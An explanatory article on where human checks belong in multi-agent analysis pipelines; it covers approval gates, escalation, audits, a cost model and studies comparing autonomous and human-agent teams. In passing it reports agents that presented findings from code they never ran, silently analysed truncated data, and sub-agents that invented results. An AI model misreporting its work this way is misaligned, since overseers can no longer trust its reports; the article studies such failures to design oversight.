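# Where human judgement should enter multi-agent analysis pipelines: autonomous and human-agent teams compared

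## Analysis pipelines, agents and points of human judgement

An analysis pipeline is a sequence of steps that turns a question and some data into a finding that someone will act on. Hospitals use pipelines to read X-rays, ministries use them to prepare policy reports, and retailers use them to decide how much stock to order. People used to carry out all the steps, with software to do the arithmetic. Agents can now carry out many of the steps, and sometimes all of them. An agent is an AI model, usually a large language model like the one behind ChatGPT, that chooses and carries out several steps with tools, for example by running code or searching files.

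An autonomous team consists of several agents that complete an analysis with no human input between the request and the result. A human-agent team includes at least one person who contributes, decides or checks during the analysis. In both cases, a person asks the question and a person receives the answer. An organisation that wants people to take part during the analysis has to choose which steps involve them, because each check takes somebody's time, may lower the pipeline's throughput (the number of analyses it completes in a given time) and may not improve the finding.

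*A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the division of labour between people and agents that work with data on a scale from level 0 to level 5, modelled on the scale for self-driving cars. At level 2 a person lays out the pipeline and agents carry out parts of it. At level 3 the agents lay it out and a person supervises. At level 4 nobody supervises, and the agents also look for problems to solve. The scale helps settle who is in charge, but a company can't use a single grade for a whole pipeline to decide at which step to put its one experienced analyst.

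### A worked example: why are customers leaving?

In an invented example, a company sells a service by monthly subscription. Cancellations rose in the spring, and the sales director wants to know why. She gives the question to five agents, which plan the analysis, retrieve the data, analyse them, check the calculations and write the report. An hour later, the agents report that a price rise in March drove customers away and that the company should offer a discount to those who remain.

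The answer is wrong because most of the customers counted as lost are still paying. In March the company also moved several thousand customers from an old product to a new one, and the billing database recorded each move as a cancellation followed by a new subscription.

A person could have entered this pipeline at several steps. Before anything runs, somebody has to set the question. "Leaving" might mean that customers stopped paying, let a contract lapse, or still pay but no longer log in. The right choice depends on how the director intends to use the answer, which she knows better than the agents do.

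Somebody could also supply two kinds of context. Domain knowledge is shared by a profession. People who study subscriptions know, for instance, that cancellations bunch around renewal dates. Organisational knowledge is specific to one organisation and includes its definitions, plans, history and priorities. The March move is an example. A language model may well have learned domain knowledge from its training text, but organisational knowledge may exist only in an old email thread and in the memory of two people in billing.

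The plan comes next. Suppose it proposes to count cancellations per month from the billing table and to compare customers by the price they pay. A billing manager who reads this has a good chance of questioning the use of the billing table before any agent has run code.

Once the agents have retrieved the data and run the calculations, a person can check the results, starting with whether the number of customers in the analysis matches the number in the company's records. Such simple checks catch real faults. Lee, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *VIDEE*, asked a coding agent to analyse 2,000 news articles. In one session the agent joined the articles together and cut the text off at a million characters, so it analysed only 500 to 700 of them, and it gave no warning. In three of the six sessions that required a whole pipeline, it never ran its code but presented findings as if it had. The agent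 used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model several generations old, so those rates are out of date, but counting the inputs is still as good a check as it was then.

A finding can be wrong even when every calculation is right, because the results may be misinterpreted. The billing table correctly shows a jump in cancellations in March, but determining whether the jump means customers were unhappy requires knowledge of the company that recalculation can't provide.

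Last, a person can sign the report to accept accountability for it. Accountability is the duty of a named person or body to explain a result and bear the consequences if it is wrong. To sign in good conscience, the director needs the report's provenance, the record of who or what produced, changed and approved each part.

The steps depend on one another. Zhu and colleagues describe how an agent that misreads the structure of a database goes on to write a wrong query, prepare the data badly, produce a misleading analysis and prompt a bad decision. In the customer example the checking agent recalculates everything from the same billing table and gets the same numbers. The earlier a person catches the mistake, the less work the agents have to repeat. But somebody who approves the plan at nine o'clock cannot catch an arithmetic slip that an agent makes at ten, so moving all human attention to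 the start isn't a solution either. (Finer divisions exist: Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use eight phases, from setting the scope and permissions of a run to auditing it afterwards.)

### Ways of involving a person

An oversight point is a place in a pipeline where a person can inspect, change or stop the work before it continues. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that surrounds the models, describes three common patterns: approval before an action, review after it, and escalation when something looks risky. In practice, people also audit a sample of the work or do it jointly with the agents.

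An approval gate is an oversight point where work waits until a named person approves the next step. The company could hold back all data retrieval until the billing manager agrees to the plan. A gate needs rules for approval, refusal and no response. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes a gate from n8n, a platform on which users build automated processes by connecting blocks on a screen. A model drafts a text, and a person receives it by email or Slack. If the person approves, the workflow publishes the text; if the person refuses, it follows a separate branch; and if nobody answers in time, the request goes to a manager.

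With review after a step, the agents do the work first and a person inspects the result. Judging an actual table is often easier than judging a plan to make one, but the agents may have to redo the step. The method suits only reversible steps, so it works for a query, which an agent can rerun, but not for sending a discount offer to 4,000 customers.

Escalation means passing a case to a person when a rule or a measure of uncertainty flags it. Another n8n workflow that Tang and colleagues examined reads invoices, checks them for duplicates and compares them with a database. It sends only ambiguous invoices to a person, who marks them as paid or unpaid or archives them. Reviewers spend their time on the cases that seem to need it, but they don't see problems that aren't flagged. In the customer example, there may be no flag, because the figures agree with one another, the format is correct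 and nothing prompts the agents to report uncertainty.

In an audit, a person examines a random sample of the finished work, whether or not anything looks wrong. Audits protect few individual analyses, but they let the company estimate how often errors go unnoticed. Escalation alone cannot provide that estimate because nobody looks at the cases that raise no signal, so the two methods complement each other. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed teams that use both, including one whose agents help clinicians obtain insurance approvals. In that team's system, a model scores its confidence in each response, and experts review the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

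In joint work, the person contributes throughout instead of only ruling on finished pieces. Lee and colleagues built the VIDEE system for this. In their illustration, a junior analyst wants to find themes in customer comments. She steers an agent's search for a plan, runs each step of the resulting pipeline, edits the instructions for judging customers' mood and sets the criteria for evaluating the output. This takes far more time than clicking "approve", but it also lets her raise things that no agent would have asked about.

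A pipeline can mix all of these. Zhou and colleagues treat autonomy as a setting that operators can adjust for each task and tool, so the company could let agents read the billing table freely and require a gate for anything that reaches a customer.

### Four stages of automation

The idea that a system can be automatic in one part and manual in another is older than language models. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a system's functions into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the decision. Designers can choose a different level of automation for each class, from fully manual to fully automatic.

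In the customer example, agents acquire information when they pull the billing records and analyse it when they compare groups of customers. Selecting the decision means settling on the price rise as the cause and the discount as the remedy, and carrying it out means sending the offers. A cautious company might automate acquisition and analysis almost completely, have agents propose options for the decision, and leave sending the offers to its staff. The plan fits this scheme awkwardly because it is a decision, about what to count and from which table, that comes before agents acquire any information. A company that reviews only the choice of cause and remedy will therefore leave the plan unchecked.

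Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge automation first by its effects on human performance, then by its reliability and how serious a decision's consequences are. They also warned that automation changes what people do and can require them to coordinate in new ways. For example, analysts who now read tables built by agents may know them less well than the tables they used to build themselves.

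Researchers dispute how well such schemes predict behaviour. In an exchange with Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, which leaves a frustrating gap between prediction and observation. The four classes are safer for describing where a person works in a pipeline than for predicting how well that person will perform there.

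### What an oversight point is worth

Whether a check pays for itself is partly a matter of arithmetic. The expected value of an oversight point, per analysis, is

V = p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·W − c

Here p is the chance that the work contains an error when it reaches the reviewer. The detection rate, d, is the share of errors that the reviewer finds, and L is the loss the company avoids each time the reviewer finds one. The false-alarm rate, f, is the chance that the reviewer objects to sound work. W is the cost of such an objection, and c is the cost of the review.

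Gains and losses can both be measured in hours. Suppose that one customer analysis in five contains a serious error (p = 0.2), that the reviewer finds 60% of these errors (d = 0.6), and that each one found saves a 40-hour week of rework (L = 40). The reviewer also wrongly objects to 5% of sound analyses (f = 0.05), each false alarm leads to ten hours of needless checking (W = 10), and a review takes two hours (c = 2). The benefit is 0.2 × 0.6 × 40 = 4.8 hours per analysis. False alarms take up 0.8 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.4 hours. The net value is 4.8 − 0.4 − 2 = 2.4 hours per analysis.

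If the reviewer finds only 30% of the errors, the benefit halves to 2.4 hours. False alarms and review time still take 2.4 hours, so the net value is zero. Below that detection rate, the company loses time by having the work reviewed. It wouldn't notice the loss, because errors that the reviewer misses don't appear in the review record. The company therefore has to measure the detection rate, for instance by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer finds.

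The error rate and the time lost to a missed error matter as much as the detection rate. With the detection rate back at 60%, the same review takes roughly as much time as it saves when one analysis in ten contains an error, so a check that saved time last year can stop doing so as the agents improve. But if a missed error wastes 400 hours, even a reviewer who finds only one error in ten is worth 5.6 hours per analysis.

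Adding a second reviewer can take more time than it saves. If the first finds 60% of the errors and the agents correct them, the share of faulty analyses falls from 20% to 8%. An identical second review then has a net value of 1.92 − 0.46 − 2 hours, a loss of about half an hour each time. This estimate is probably generous, because it assumes that the second reviewer also finds 60% of the remaining errors, which are the ones the first reviewer overlooked.

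The formula also helps to compare arrangements. Suppose 20 of 100 analyses are faulty, the original figures still apply, and an uncertainty signal that costs nothing flags 30 analyses, including 14 of the faulty ones.

| Arrangement | Reviewed | Errors found | Loss avoided (hours) | False alarms (hours) | Review time (hours) | Net value (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every analysis | 100 | 12 | 480 | 40 | 200 | 240 |
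| Escalation on the signal | 30 | 8.4 | 336 | 8 | 60 | 268 |
| Random audit | 10 | 1.2 | 48 | 4 | 20 | 24 |

Escalation comes out slightly ahead and takes less than a third of the reviewers' time, but it lets more errors through. Reviewing everything becomes the better choice once each error takes up more than about 48 hours. The audit looks poor in this table because no column shows what the company learns from it about its error rate.

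The formula leaves out some of what people contribute, including accountability. The company may need a named person to answer for the report, even if that person never finds an error, because a regulator or an angry customer will want someone to explain it. The formula also leaves out knowledge that a person adds to a correct analysis. Suppose the price rise did drive customers away, as the analysis found, but the director points out that the company will drop the product in the autumn, so the discount is pointless. She has improved the outcome a good deal, but the formula would count only her two hours and not the benefit. The formula also includes only the reviewer's working time in c, not the days that an analysis may spend waiting in a queue.

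### How common human checks are

Tang and colleagues analysed the files of 6,003 public n8n workflows that include a language model and traced where the model's output could go. In 167 of them (2.78%), the output passed through a human step before it reached an outside service, such as email or a database. In 41.80% it passed only through the workflow's own logic, such as a condition or format check, and in 26.52% it went straight to the outside service. Most of the rest had no route to an outside service. Of the 4,268 workflows that did, only about 4% had a human step on that route.

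That is low, but Tang and colleagues counted a human step only where a file contained an explicit approval block or phrase, so they would have missed a person who reads every report before forwarding it. Public templates also tend to be tutorials and demonstrations, and the files show how a workflow was designed, not what happened when it ran. Data analysis and reporting was the main task in only 402 of the workflows, so the study is weak evidence about analysis pipelines in particular.

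Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agent systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 who reported how many steps their agents run before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. Of the 31 who described how they evaluate their systems, 74% relied on people to judge the outputs.

These figures don't mean that three quarters of deployed agents have an approval gate. Human evaluation here includes experts judging test outputs during development, and an "intervention" after five steps might just be a user typing the next request. The respondents came largely through the researchers' professional networks and events, and Pan and colleagues advise against treating the shares as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. Together, the survey and interviews support the conclusion that teams that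 stand to lose something if an agent fails deliberately keep runs short because they don't yet trust agents on long ones.

Users also don't always use the approval gates available to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions, including those with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code proceed without asking for any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users allow this more often as they gain experience.

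## Autonomous agents compared with human-agent teams: a data-science competition and a meta-analysis

Users who stop approving an agent's actions assume that it does as well without them. Researchers can test this by giving the same analyses to agents alone and to people working with AI. Luo, Du and colleagues (2026) did so with 17 prediction problems in *AgentDS Technical Report* and concluded that people and AI together outperform either alone. Their data support a narrower claim, and the average result across a much larger body of experiments is the opposite.

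### The AgentDS competition

The challenges came from commerce, food production, healthcare, insurance, manufacturing and retail banking. Entrants had to predict, for instance, how much a shop would sell, which insurance claims were fraudulent or which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For each challenge they received a main table and extra material such as photographs, scanned bills, clinical notes or further tables.

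Luo and colleagues generated all the data synthetically after studying what drives outcomes in each industry. They moved some of the information that determines the right answer from the main table to the extra material, then checked that a standard method did poorly on the table alone. Because the companies and hospitals are fictional, the challenges tested domain knowledge but not knowledge of a particular organisation.

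The competition ran for ten days, from 18 to 27 October 2025. Entrants could form teams of up to four, use any AI tools and make up to 100 submissions per challenge. Twenty-nine teams, with 80 members in total, submitted valid entries.

Because the challenges use different measures of accuracy, Luo and colleagues scored teams by rank. A team's score on one challenge is

q = (n + 1 − r) / n

where n is the number of teams that entered the challenge and r is the team's rank among them. With 20 entrants, first place earns 1, tenth place 0.55 and last place 0.05. A team that doesn't enter a challenge scores zero on it. The overall score averages the challenges within each industry and then the six industries.

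After the competition, Luo and colleagues ran AI systems without human help and worked out where each would have placed. Three were agents: Claude Code and two browser-based data analysis tools, MorphMind and Julius AI. All three used Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026. They had ten minutes per challenge to write code, run it, look at the results and submit, and their best submission counted. In the other five runs, a language model wrote a complete program in a single answer, with no chance to test it.

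| Entry | Type | Overall score | Place among 29 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best team | People with AI tools | 0.860 | 1 |
| MorphMind | Agent | 0.510 | 9 |
| Claude Code | Agent | 0.458 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Single answer | 0.415 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Single answer | 0.391 | 11 |
| Julius AI | Agent | 0.382 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Single answer | 0.325 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Single answer | 0.216 | 14 |
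| GPT-4o | Single answer | 0.183 | 14 |
| Median team | People with AI tools | 0.156 | – |

(Four systems share 11th place because Luo and colleagues placed each one separately, and no team scored between 0.325 and 0.415.)

The best agent finished ahead of 21 human teams and behind eight, although it worked for only ten minutes per challenge and the teams had ten days and could use any AI tool they wanted. Luo and colleagues emphasise the eight teams that beat it, and the top team did so by a large margin.

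### A roof that isn't in the table

The same group had tested the design a year earlier on one insurance problem. In *Can Agentic AI Match the Performance of Human Data Scientists?*, Luo, Du and colleagues (2025) invented 2,000 insured homes, and the task was to predict each home's losses in the following year. A table gives each home's value, age, wall type and exposure to storms, and the owner's credit score. It omits the roof's condition, but each home also has an aerial picture, made with an image generator, that shows the roof in good, fair or bad condition.

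The roof affects losses far more than anything else. In the formulas that produce the losses, a bad roof multiplies the expected number of claims by about 11 and the average cost of a claim by about 7.4, so the expected loss is about 81 times that of a good roof. Having wooden walls instead of brick adds 2%.

Luo and colleagues scored predictions with the normalised Gini coefficient, which is 1 if a method ranks the homes perfectly from most to least costly and 0 if it ranks them at random.

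| Information the method used | Normalised Gini |
|---|---|
| Table only | 0.38 |
| Table and pictures sorted automatically into three groups | 0.50 |
| Table and roof condition as judged by GPT-4o mini | 0.73 |
| Table and detailed image features from a vision model | 0.77 |
| Table and true roof condition | 0.83 |
| The formulas that generated the data | 0.84 |

The table's first row is labelled "agentic AI" and the next four are labelled "data scientists", but no agent or person took part. These five rows come from the same statistical method, a random forest, with different inputs. Labelling the first row "agentic AI" assumes that an agent would ignore the pictures, which is the point in dispute.

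The labels also fit the third row poorly, because GPT-4o mini, which judged the roofs, is itself a small AI model. Its judgements recovered most of the lost accuracy, so a person would not have to inspect 2,000 roofs. Someone who knows insurance could read the plan, notice that it doesn't use the pictures, and have a model inspect them.

Four of the AgentDS challenges included images. Luo and colleagues found that the agents failed to extract or properly use what the images contained, for example in insurance pricing and product recommendation. Human entrants recognised that the images mattered and ran established image-recognition models on them. The agents could have run the same models but did not decide to.

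### What team members did

The teams' competition reports describe similar decisions. People worked out why a model performed badly, for instance because it underestimated peaks in demand or because the test data differed from the training data, and then told an agent what to change. Some rejected agents' elaborate methods after finding that these lowered their scores. Others chose a model that did slightly worse in their own tests because they suspected the better one was fitting quirks in the data. Several teams began with fully autonomous agents and gave up on them, in one case because of the cost and the effort of writing instructions.

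In healthcare, entrants compared patients' vital signs with medically normal ranges. Luo and colleagues correctly note that the data cannot reveal these ranges, but a normal resting heart rate, for example, is in medical textbooks and so almost certainly in a language model's training text. Here too, the entrants contributed by thinking to use a well-known fact.

*Human-Guided Agentic AI for Multimodal Clinical Prediction* (Pulavarthy, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is one healthcare team's account of its own work in the competition. The team finished fifth in healthcare and third on the challenge of predicting whether a patient would be ready to go home by the eleventh day. Its agent's first model for that challenge used only the hospital unit and the reason for admission. The model scored 0.49 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect and guessing earns about 0.5 here. The score rose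 to 0.67 when the team told the agent to summarise ten days of vital signs. Keywords from the nurses' and doctors' notes added nothing. Joining the patient's other records raised the score to 0.73, and the final entry scored 0.79.

These are large gains from fairly ordinary instructions. On a second challenge, predicting emergency-department costs, the same team overrode the agent's proposal for combining several models, fearing overfitting on only 2,000 patients. That round of changes, which also included new data from scanned bills, cut the average error from $467 to about $459. The error varied by roughly $20 between test splits, so the team made little measurable difference on this challenge.

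The account also does not show whether a better agent would have needed the help. It compares the team's final models with its own agent's first attempts, and people often improve on their first attempts too. On the discharge challenge, MorphMind later outscored about 78% of the teams that entered, without anyone telling it to look at the vital signs.

### What the competition can support

Luo and colleagues claim that collaboration between people and AI beats "either alone", but the competition compared it only with AI alone. Every team could use AI, and no group of people worked without it, so the results don't measure how much the AI helped them.

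The other half, that teams beat AI alone, holds for the best eight teams under the contest's conditions. Some of those conditions put the agents at a disadvantage. The agents had ten minutes for each of 17 challenges, less than three hours in total, while the teams had ten days. Luo and colleagues also built the data so that generic methods would fail. That makes sense in a test of domain insight, but the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary company work. For the single-answer runs, they switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could and gave the models the names of images and PDF files but not their contents.

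Other conditions favoured the AI. The agents ran on a model from 2026, while the teams had only the tools of October 2025. Even more important, teams scored zero on challenges they skipped. A team that won every challenge in one industry and entered no others would score 1/6, or 0.167, which is above the median of 0.156. Many of the 21 teams below MorphMind must therefore have skipped much of the contest. MorphMind's score of 0.510 means that it beat about half of the teams that entered a typical challenge, so it performed like an average team that entered every challenge.

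Two of the paper's authors disclose that they are affiliated with the company that makes MorphMind. This is a reason to be cautious about MorphMind's lead over Claude Code, but it does little to explain a conclusion that favours people.

The results are also becoming outdated, because developers have since released stronger models than any in the table. In the single-answer runs, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 0.183 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.415 under the same procedure. The data and scoring system are public, so others can repeat the test, though a fair repeat would give the human teams newer tools as well.

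### Six days on an open question

Some evidence suggests that more time alone wouldn't close the gap. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents six days, $3,000 to spend on model use and further credit for computing. The agents worked on the central research questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public, so they couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from a model's training data.

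The system was an autonomous team in which a lead agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, could hand work to sub-agents and ask one of them to review its drafts. At the end, the original researchers graded the two papers as conference submissions on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. Kirgis and colleagues stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the original five-day deadline by a day and ask for more readable text. The graders found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and close to their own early ideas.

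The problems began when those ideas met difficulties. In the persona project, the agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it got a quick positive result from the first and stopped exploring after five hours. In the other project, it tried six approaches and dropped them all within fourteen hours based on small tests. It used the 110 hours left before the original deadline to argue that no such detector could exist. One grader called this reasoning a "proof by example" fallacy.

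More checking by AI didn't solve the problem. Across about fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewing sub-agent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later. But it listed fatal objections alongside minor ones, and the lead agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. Factual checks worked better, and the lead agent caught all five cases in which sub-agents invented or misreported results.

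This suggests a place for a person: the moment when agents want to abandon a promising idea or settle on a weak one. Someone who knew the field could have looked at the small tests at hour fourteen and sent the agents back. Kirgis and colleagues did not test such an arrangement, though, and they had no group of researchers who worked under the same six-day limit. (The original researchers took months.)

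The evidence is also limited because it covers only two questions. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they list as a possible bias. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw many of the same weaknesses, but the agent spent its budget in two days, whereas more than half had gone unused before. They plan further runs with newer models.

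### A test for synergy

To show that people and AI do better together than apart, an experiment has to measure three results under the same conditions: people alone (H), AI alone (A) and the combination (T). Synergy is the difference between the combination and whichever of the other two is better:

synergy = T − max(H, A)

Augmentation, the improvement of a human-agent team over people alone (T − H), is the easier target. AgentDS measured human-agent teams (T) over ten days and autonomous agents (A) over ten minutes, but it did not measure people working alone (H).

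A human-AI team can achieve augmentation without synergy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time and the AI alone 73%. People who saw the AI's answer before deciding were right 69% of the time, 14 percentage points better than people alone but 4 points worse than the AI alone. When Cabrera and colleagues used the same set-up with pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%, a synergy of 9 points over people alone.

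Vaccaro and colleagues have pooled such experiments in two meta-analyses. The experiments measure different outcomes, such as accuracy or the quality of a text, so the results are converted to a common unit, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual results), with a small correction because small samples tend to exaggerate differences. For example, if unaided analysts average 60 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.53 means that analysts with AI average 65.3. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen analyst with AI would beat a randomly chosen one without it about 65% of the time.

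The 0.53 figure is the average augmentation in the newer meta-analysis. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. Each effect size is one comparison on one outcome, and many papers report several. The 95% confidence interval is 0.45 to 0.61, so there is little doubt that AI helps people on average in these experiments.

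Synergy, which compares human-AI combinations with the better of people alone and AI alone, was negative (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). In the analyst example, if the AI alone averaged 75 points, people working with it would average 71.5.

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis had similar results, with augmentation of 0.64 and synergy of −0.23. It covered 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older, non-generative AI. The two collections of experiments barely overlap, so the pattern seems to have persisted as the technology changed.

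The synergy figure is the less reliable of the two because it comes from only 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments, as most researchers never measured the AI alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight experiments with unusual results, it shrank to −0.20, still clearly below zero. The baseline is also a little too strict. When people and AI are about equally good, one will score higher by chance, and the comparison always uses the higher score. This can't explain cases like the hotel reviews, where the AI was far ahead, but it may make the average look somewhat worse than it is.

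Vaccaro and colleagues attribute more than 90% of the variation between results to real differences between experiments rather than to chance, so the average of −0.35 is not a reliable forecast for a particular company's pipeline.

### How the best teams can win when the average team loses

The AgentDS result conflicts less with the meta-analyses than it appears to, because Luo and colleagues compared AI with the best teams, whereas the meta-analyses compare it with average ones. Under the scoring formula, the teams that enter a challenge average just over 0.5, and the best agent scored 0.510. The average AgentDS entry from people with AI tools was therefore about as good as what that agent produced in ten minutes.

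Whether combining people with AI helps also depends on which performs better alone. In the 2024 data, combinations showed clear synergy (g = 0.46) where people outperformed the AI and a clear loss (g = −0.54) where the AI outperformed people. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI, as in the bird example. AgentDS was a favourable place to look for synergy because standard methods do badly on its problems and skilled entrants could use what they knew about hospitals or insurance.

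The kind of work differed too. About 85% of the effect sizes in the 2024 meta-analysis came from tasks with a fixed set of options, such as fake or genuine, and in more than 95% of the arrangements a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Building a prediction model over ten days is closer to what Vaccaro and colleagues call creation tasks. Creation tasks showed a synergy of 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero but was significantly better than the loss of 0.27 on decision tasks.

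Unlike participants in most experiments, AgentDS entrants also received a score from the competition's server each time they submitted predictions, so they could learn which of their ideas worked. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found only ten in which any participants were told whether their answers were right. Average synergy was 0.12 with such feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

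The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. An explanation may persuade people of a wrong answer if they never find out that it was wrong. Berger and colleagues stress that this is a correlation between studies, none of which varied feedback experimentally. If feedback does explain the difference, companies face a practical problem, because an analyst who overrules an agent's sales forecast in March may not learn until the summer who was right, and may never learn if nobody checks.

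### Dividing the work

In most of the older experiments, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and the person then chose between the two answers. Vaccaro and colleagues argued in 2024 that a better design would give each side the parts it does best, but they had only three experiments that assigned separate subtasks in advance to test this with. The average synergy in those three experiments was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with anything from a sizeable loss to a large gain.

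*AutoAnalysis* has more evidence to draw on. Vaccaro and colleagues found that both augmentation (p = 0.005) and synergy (p = 0.031) were higher where people and AI divided the work. If dividing the work made no difference, a difference in synergy at least this large would turn up about 3% of the time. That would be fairly good evidence from a single planned test, but Vaccaro and colleagues examined many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons. With a dozen independent tests and no real effects, there is a 46% chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05. They call the result exploratory, and experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

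Still, it fits what happened in AgentDS, where people chose the direction and agents wrote the code. For an analysis pipeline, it favours putting a person in sole charge of a task the agents do badly, such as deciding which data bear on the question, over asking them to check every finished result. None of these studies varied only the position of an approval gate, so they don't show which step is the best place for one.

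### The human checks in AutoAnalysis

*AutoAnalysis* is also an example of what it studies. Agents search for papers, screen and read them, extract the data and synthesise it statistically, repeating the cycle on a schedule as new papers appear. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol checks and screens the records, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reads the full papers and extracts the numbers.

Vaccaro and colleagues put most of their own judgement in before the agents started. They wrote down in advance which studies would qualify, how to search for them, what to record and how to analyse it, and they registered this plan publicly. While building the system they checked the agents' work at each stage and made changes. Once it was final, they audited 30 papers at each of three steps:

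| Step | Papers the agents handled | Papers the agents kept | Papers the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening titles and abstracts | 15,495 | 2,403 | 30 |
| Reading the full text | 2,403 | 420 | 30 |
| Extracting the data | 420 | – | 30 |

The researchers thus checked about one paper in 500 at the first step, one in 80 at the second and one in 14 at the third. They call this a sanity check, report no agreement rates and note that they did the checking themselves instead of using independent raters. Updates do not require a person's approval before they take effect.

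A second audit used an agent built on Claude Fable 5.1, a model from a different developer, and again checked 30 papers per step. The agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions. The full-text disagreements were over papers the agent couldn't obtain. It found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes for the 30 papers whose data it checked.

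That last result is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if one paper in ten contained an extraction error, a sample of 30 would contain no errors about 4% of the time, so the audit can rule out frequent errors but not occasional ones. Vaccaro and colleagues also acknowledge that models from different developers may make the same mistakes.

Earlier systems struggled most with extraction. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* (2026) reports that AI tools have left out outcomes and invented numbers at this step, and that such errors can enter the pooled result unnoticed. It also reports that AI-assisted screening finds 88% to 96% of relevant studies. The guide predates GPT-6 Astra, so *AutoAnalysis* may well do better.

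Wrongly rejected papers are harder to detect because nobody sees them again unless an audit picks them. The screening agent rejected 13,092 records. If it was wrong about 1% of them, the meta-analysis lost about 130 papers that should have been read in full, and a random sample of 30 would miss all of them about three times out of four. The researchers could learn far more by sampling a few hundred of the rejected papers alone.

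## Company data and demand forecasts: judgement that rests on organisational knowledge

The AgentDS competition used fictional companies, so it left out organisational knowledge. In a real company, an analysis can be wrong without that knowledge, as in the customer example, where the analysis did not account for the March product move.

A demand forecaster who changes employers still knows that shoppers stock up during a promotion and buy less afterwards. But she doesn't know that her new employer plans a promotion for the second week of June, that its sales table leaves out online orders, or that the sales director would rather pay to hold extra stock than risk running out.

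### Five kinds of organisational knowledge

How a company can bring such knowledge into a pipeline depends on what kind it is.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | How it can enter the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Whether an "active customer" has to pay or only to log in | Write it down, once somebody has chosen |
| History of a dataset | In March the billing system recorded product moves as cancellations | Write it down, next to the table it concerns |
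| Events not yet in the data | A large client has said on the phone that it will leave in June | Ask the people likely to know |
| Priorities and what is acceptable | Whether to protect profit or market share when a price rise would cost customers | Have an accountable person decide |
| Tacit skill | A billing manager senses that a total is too high but can't say why | Have that person look at the work |

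The categories overlap. If the finance department counts customers who pay and the product team counts customers who log in, somebody with authority over both has to choose a definition of "customer" before anyone can write it down. Agents with access to the marketing calendar can look up the promotions in it. Managers can turn some priorities into rules, such as a ceiling on discounts, but a rule won't settle a conflict that nobody foresaw.

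Tacit skill is the hardest kind of knowledge to assign to a particular point in the pipeline. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, an essay by the sociologist Yongjun Zhang (2026), sorts research tasks by how far people can reduce them to explicit rules and how much tacit knowledge they need. Zhang argues that every stage of a project includes some work to delegate and some to keep. The essay offers a framework and one example system but doesn't test the framework. If Zhang is right, a company can't collect everything its analysts know in a meeting at the start of a project.

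### How OpenAI's data agent finds out what a table means

Two AI companies have described how they supply their own data agents with organisational knowledge. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that OpenAI built for its staff. The company's data platform has more than 3,500 internal users and 70,000 datasets, and many of its tables look alike. One employee complained of spending "tons of time" working out how they differ, such as whether they include logged-out users.

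An employee types a question, for instance in Slack, and the agent finds the data, writes and runs the database queries and reports the result. Much of the preparation happens before anyone asks. Once a day, a program assembles a description of each table from three sources:

- The database supplies column names, data types, the links between tables and the queries that people ran in the past, which show the tables they usually combine.
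- Staff who know the data write descriptions of tables and columns, including what they mean for the business and any known traps.
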